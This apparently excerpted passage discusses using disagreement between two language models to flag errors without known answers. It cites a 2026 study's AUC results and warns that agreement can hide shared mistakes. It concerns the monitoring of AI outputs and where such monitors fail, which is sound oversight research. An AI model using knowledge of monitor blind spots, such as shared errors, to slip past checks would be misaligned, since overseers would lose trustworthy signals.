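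An overseer without known answers can still treat disagreement between two models as a warning. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether two measures of disagreement predict a model's errors better than the model's own uncertainty does. When Mistral-7B checked the much less accurate OLMo-7B, the better disagreement measure had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Llama-3-8B checked Qwen-7B, which was nearly as accurate as Llama, disagreement predicted errors less well than Qwen's own uncertainty, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.82.

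Agreement is harder to interpret because it could mean that both models are right or that they share a mistake. For emotion detectors, nobody has the correct answers needed to calculate R, and a third detector trained on the same labels would probably agree with the first two.
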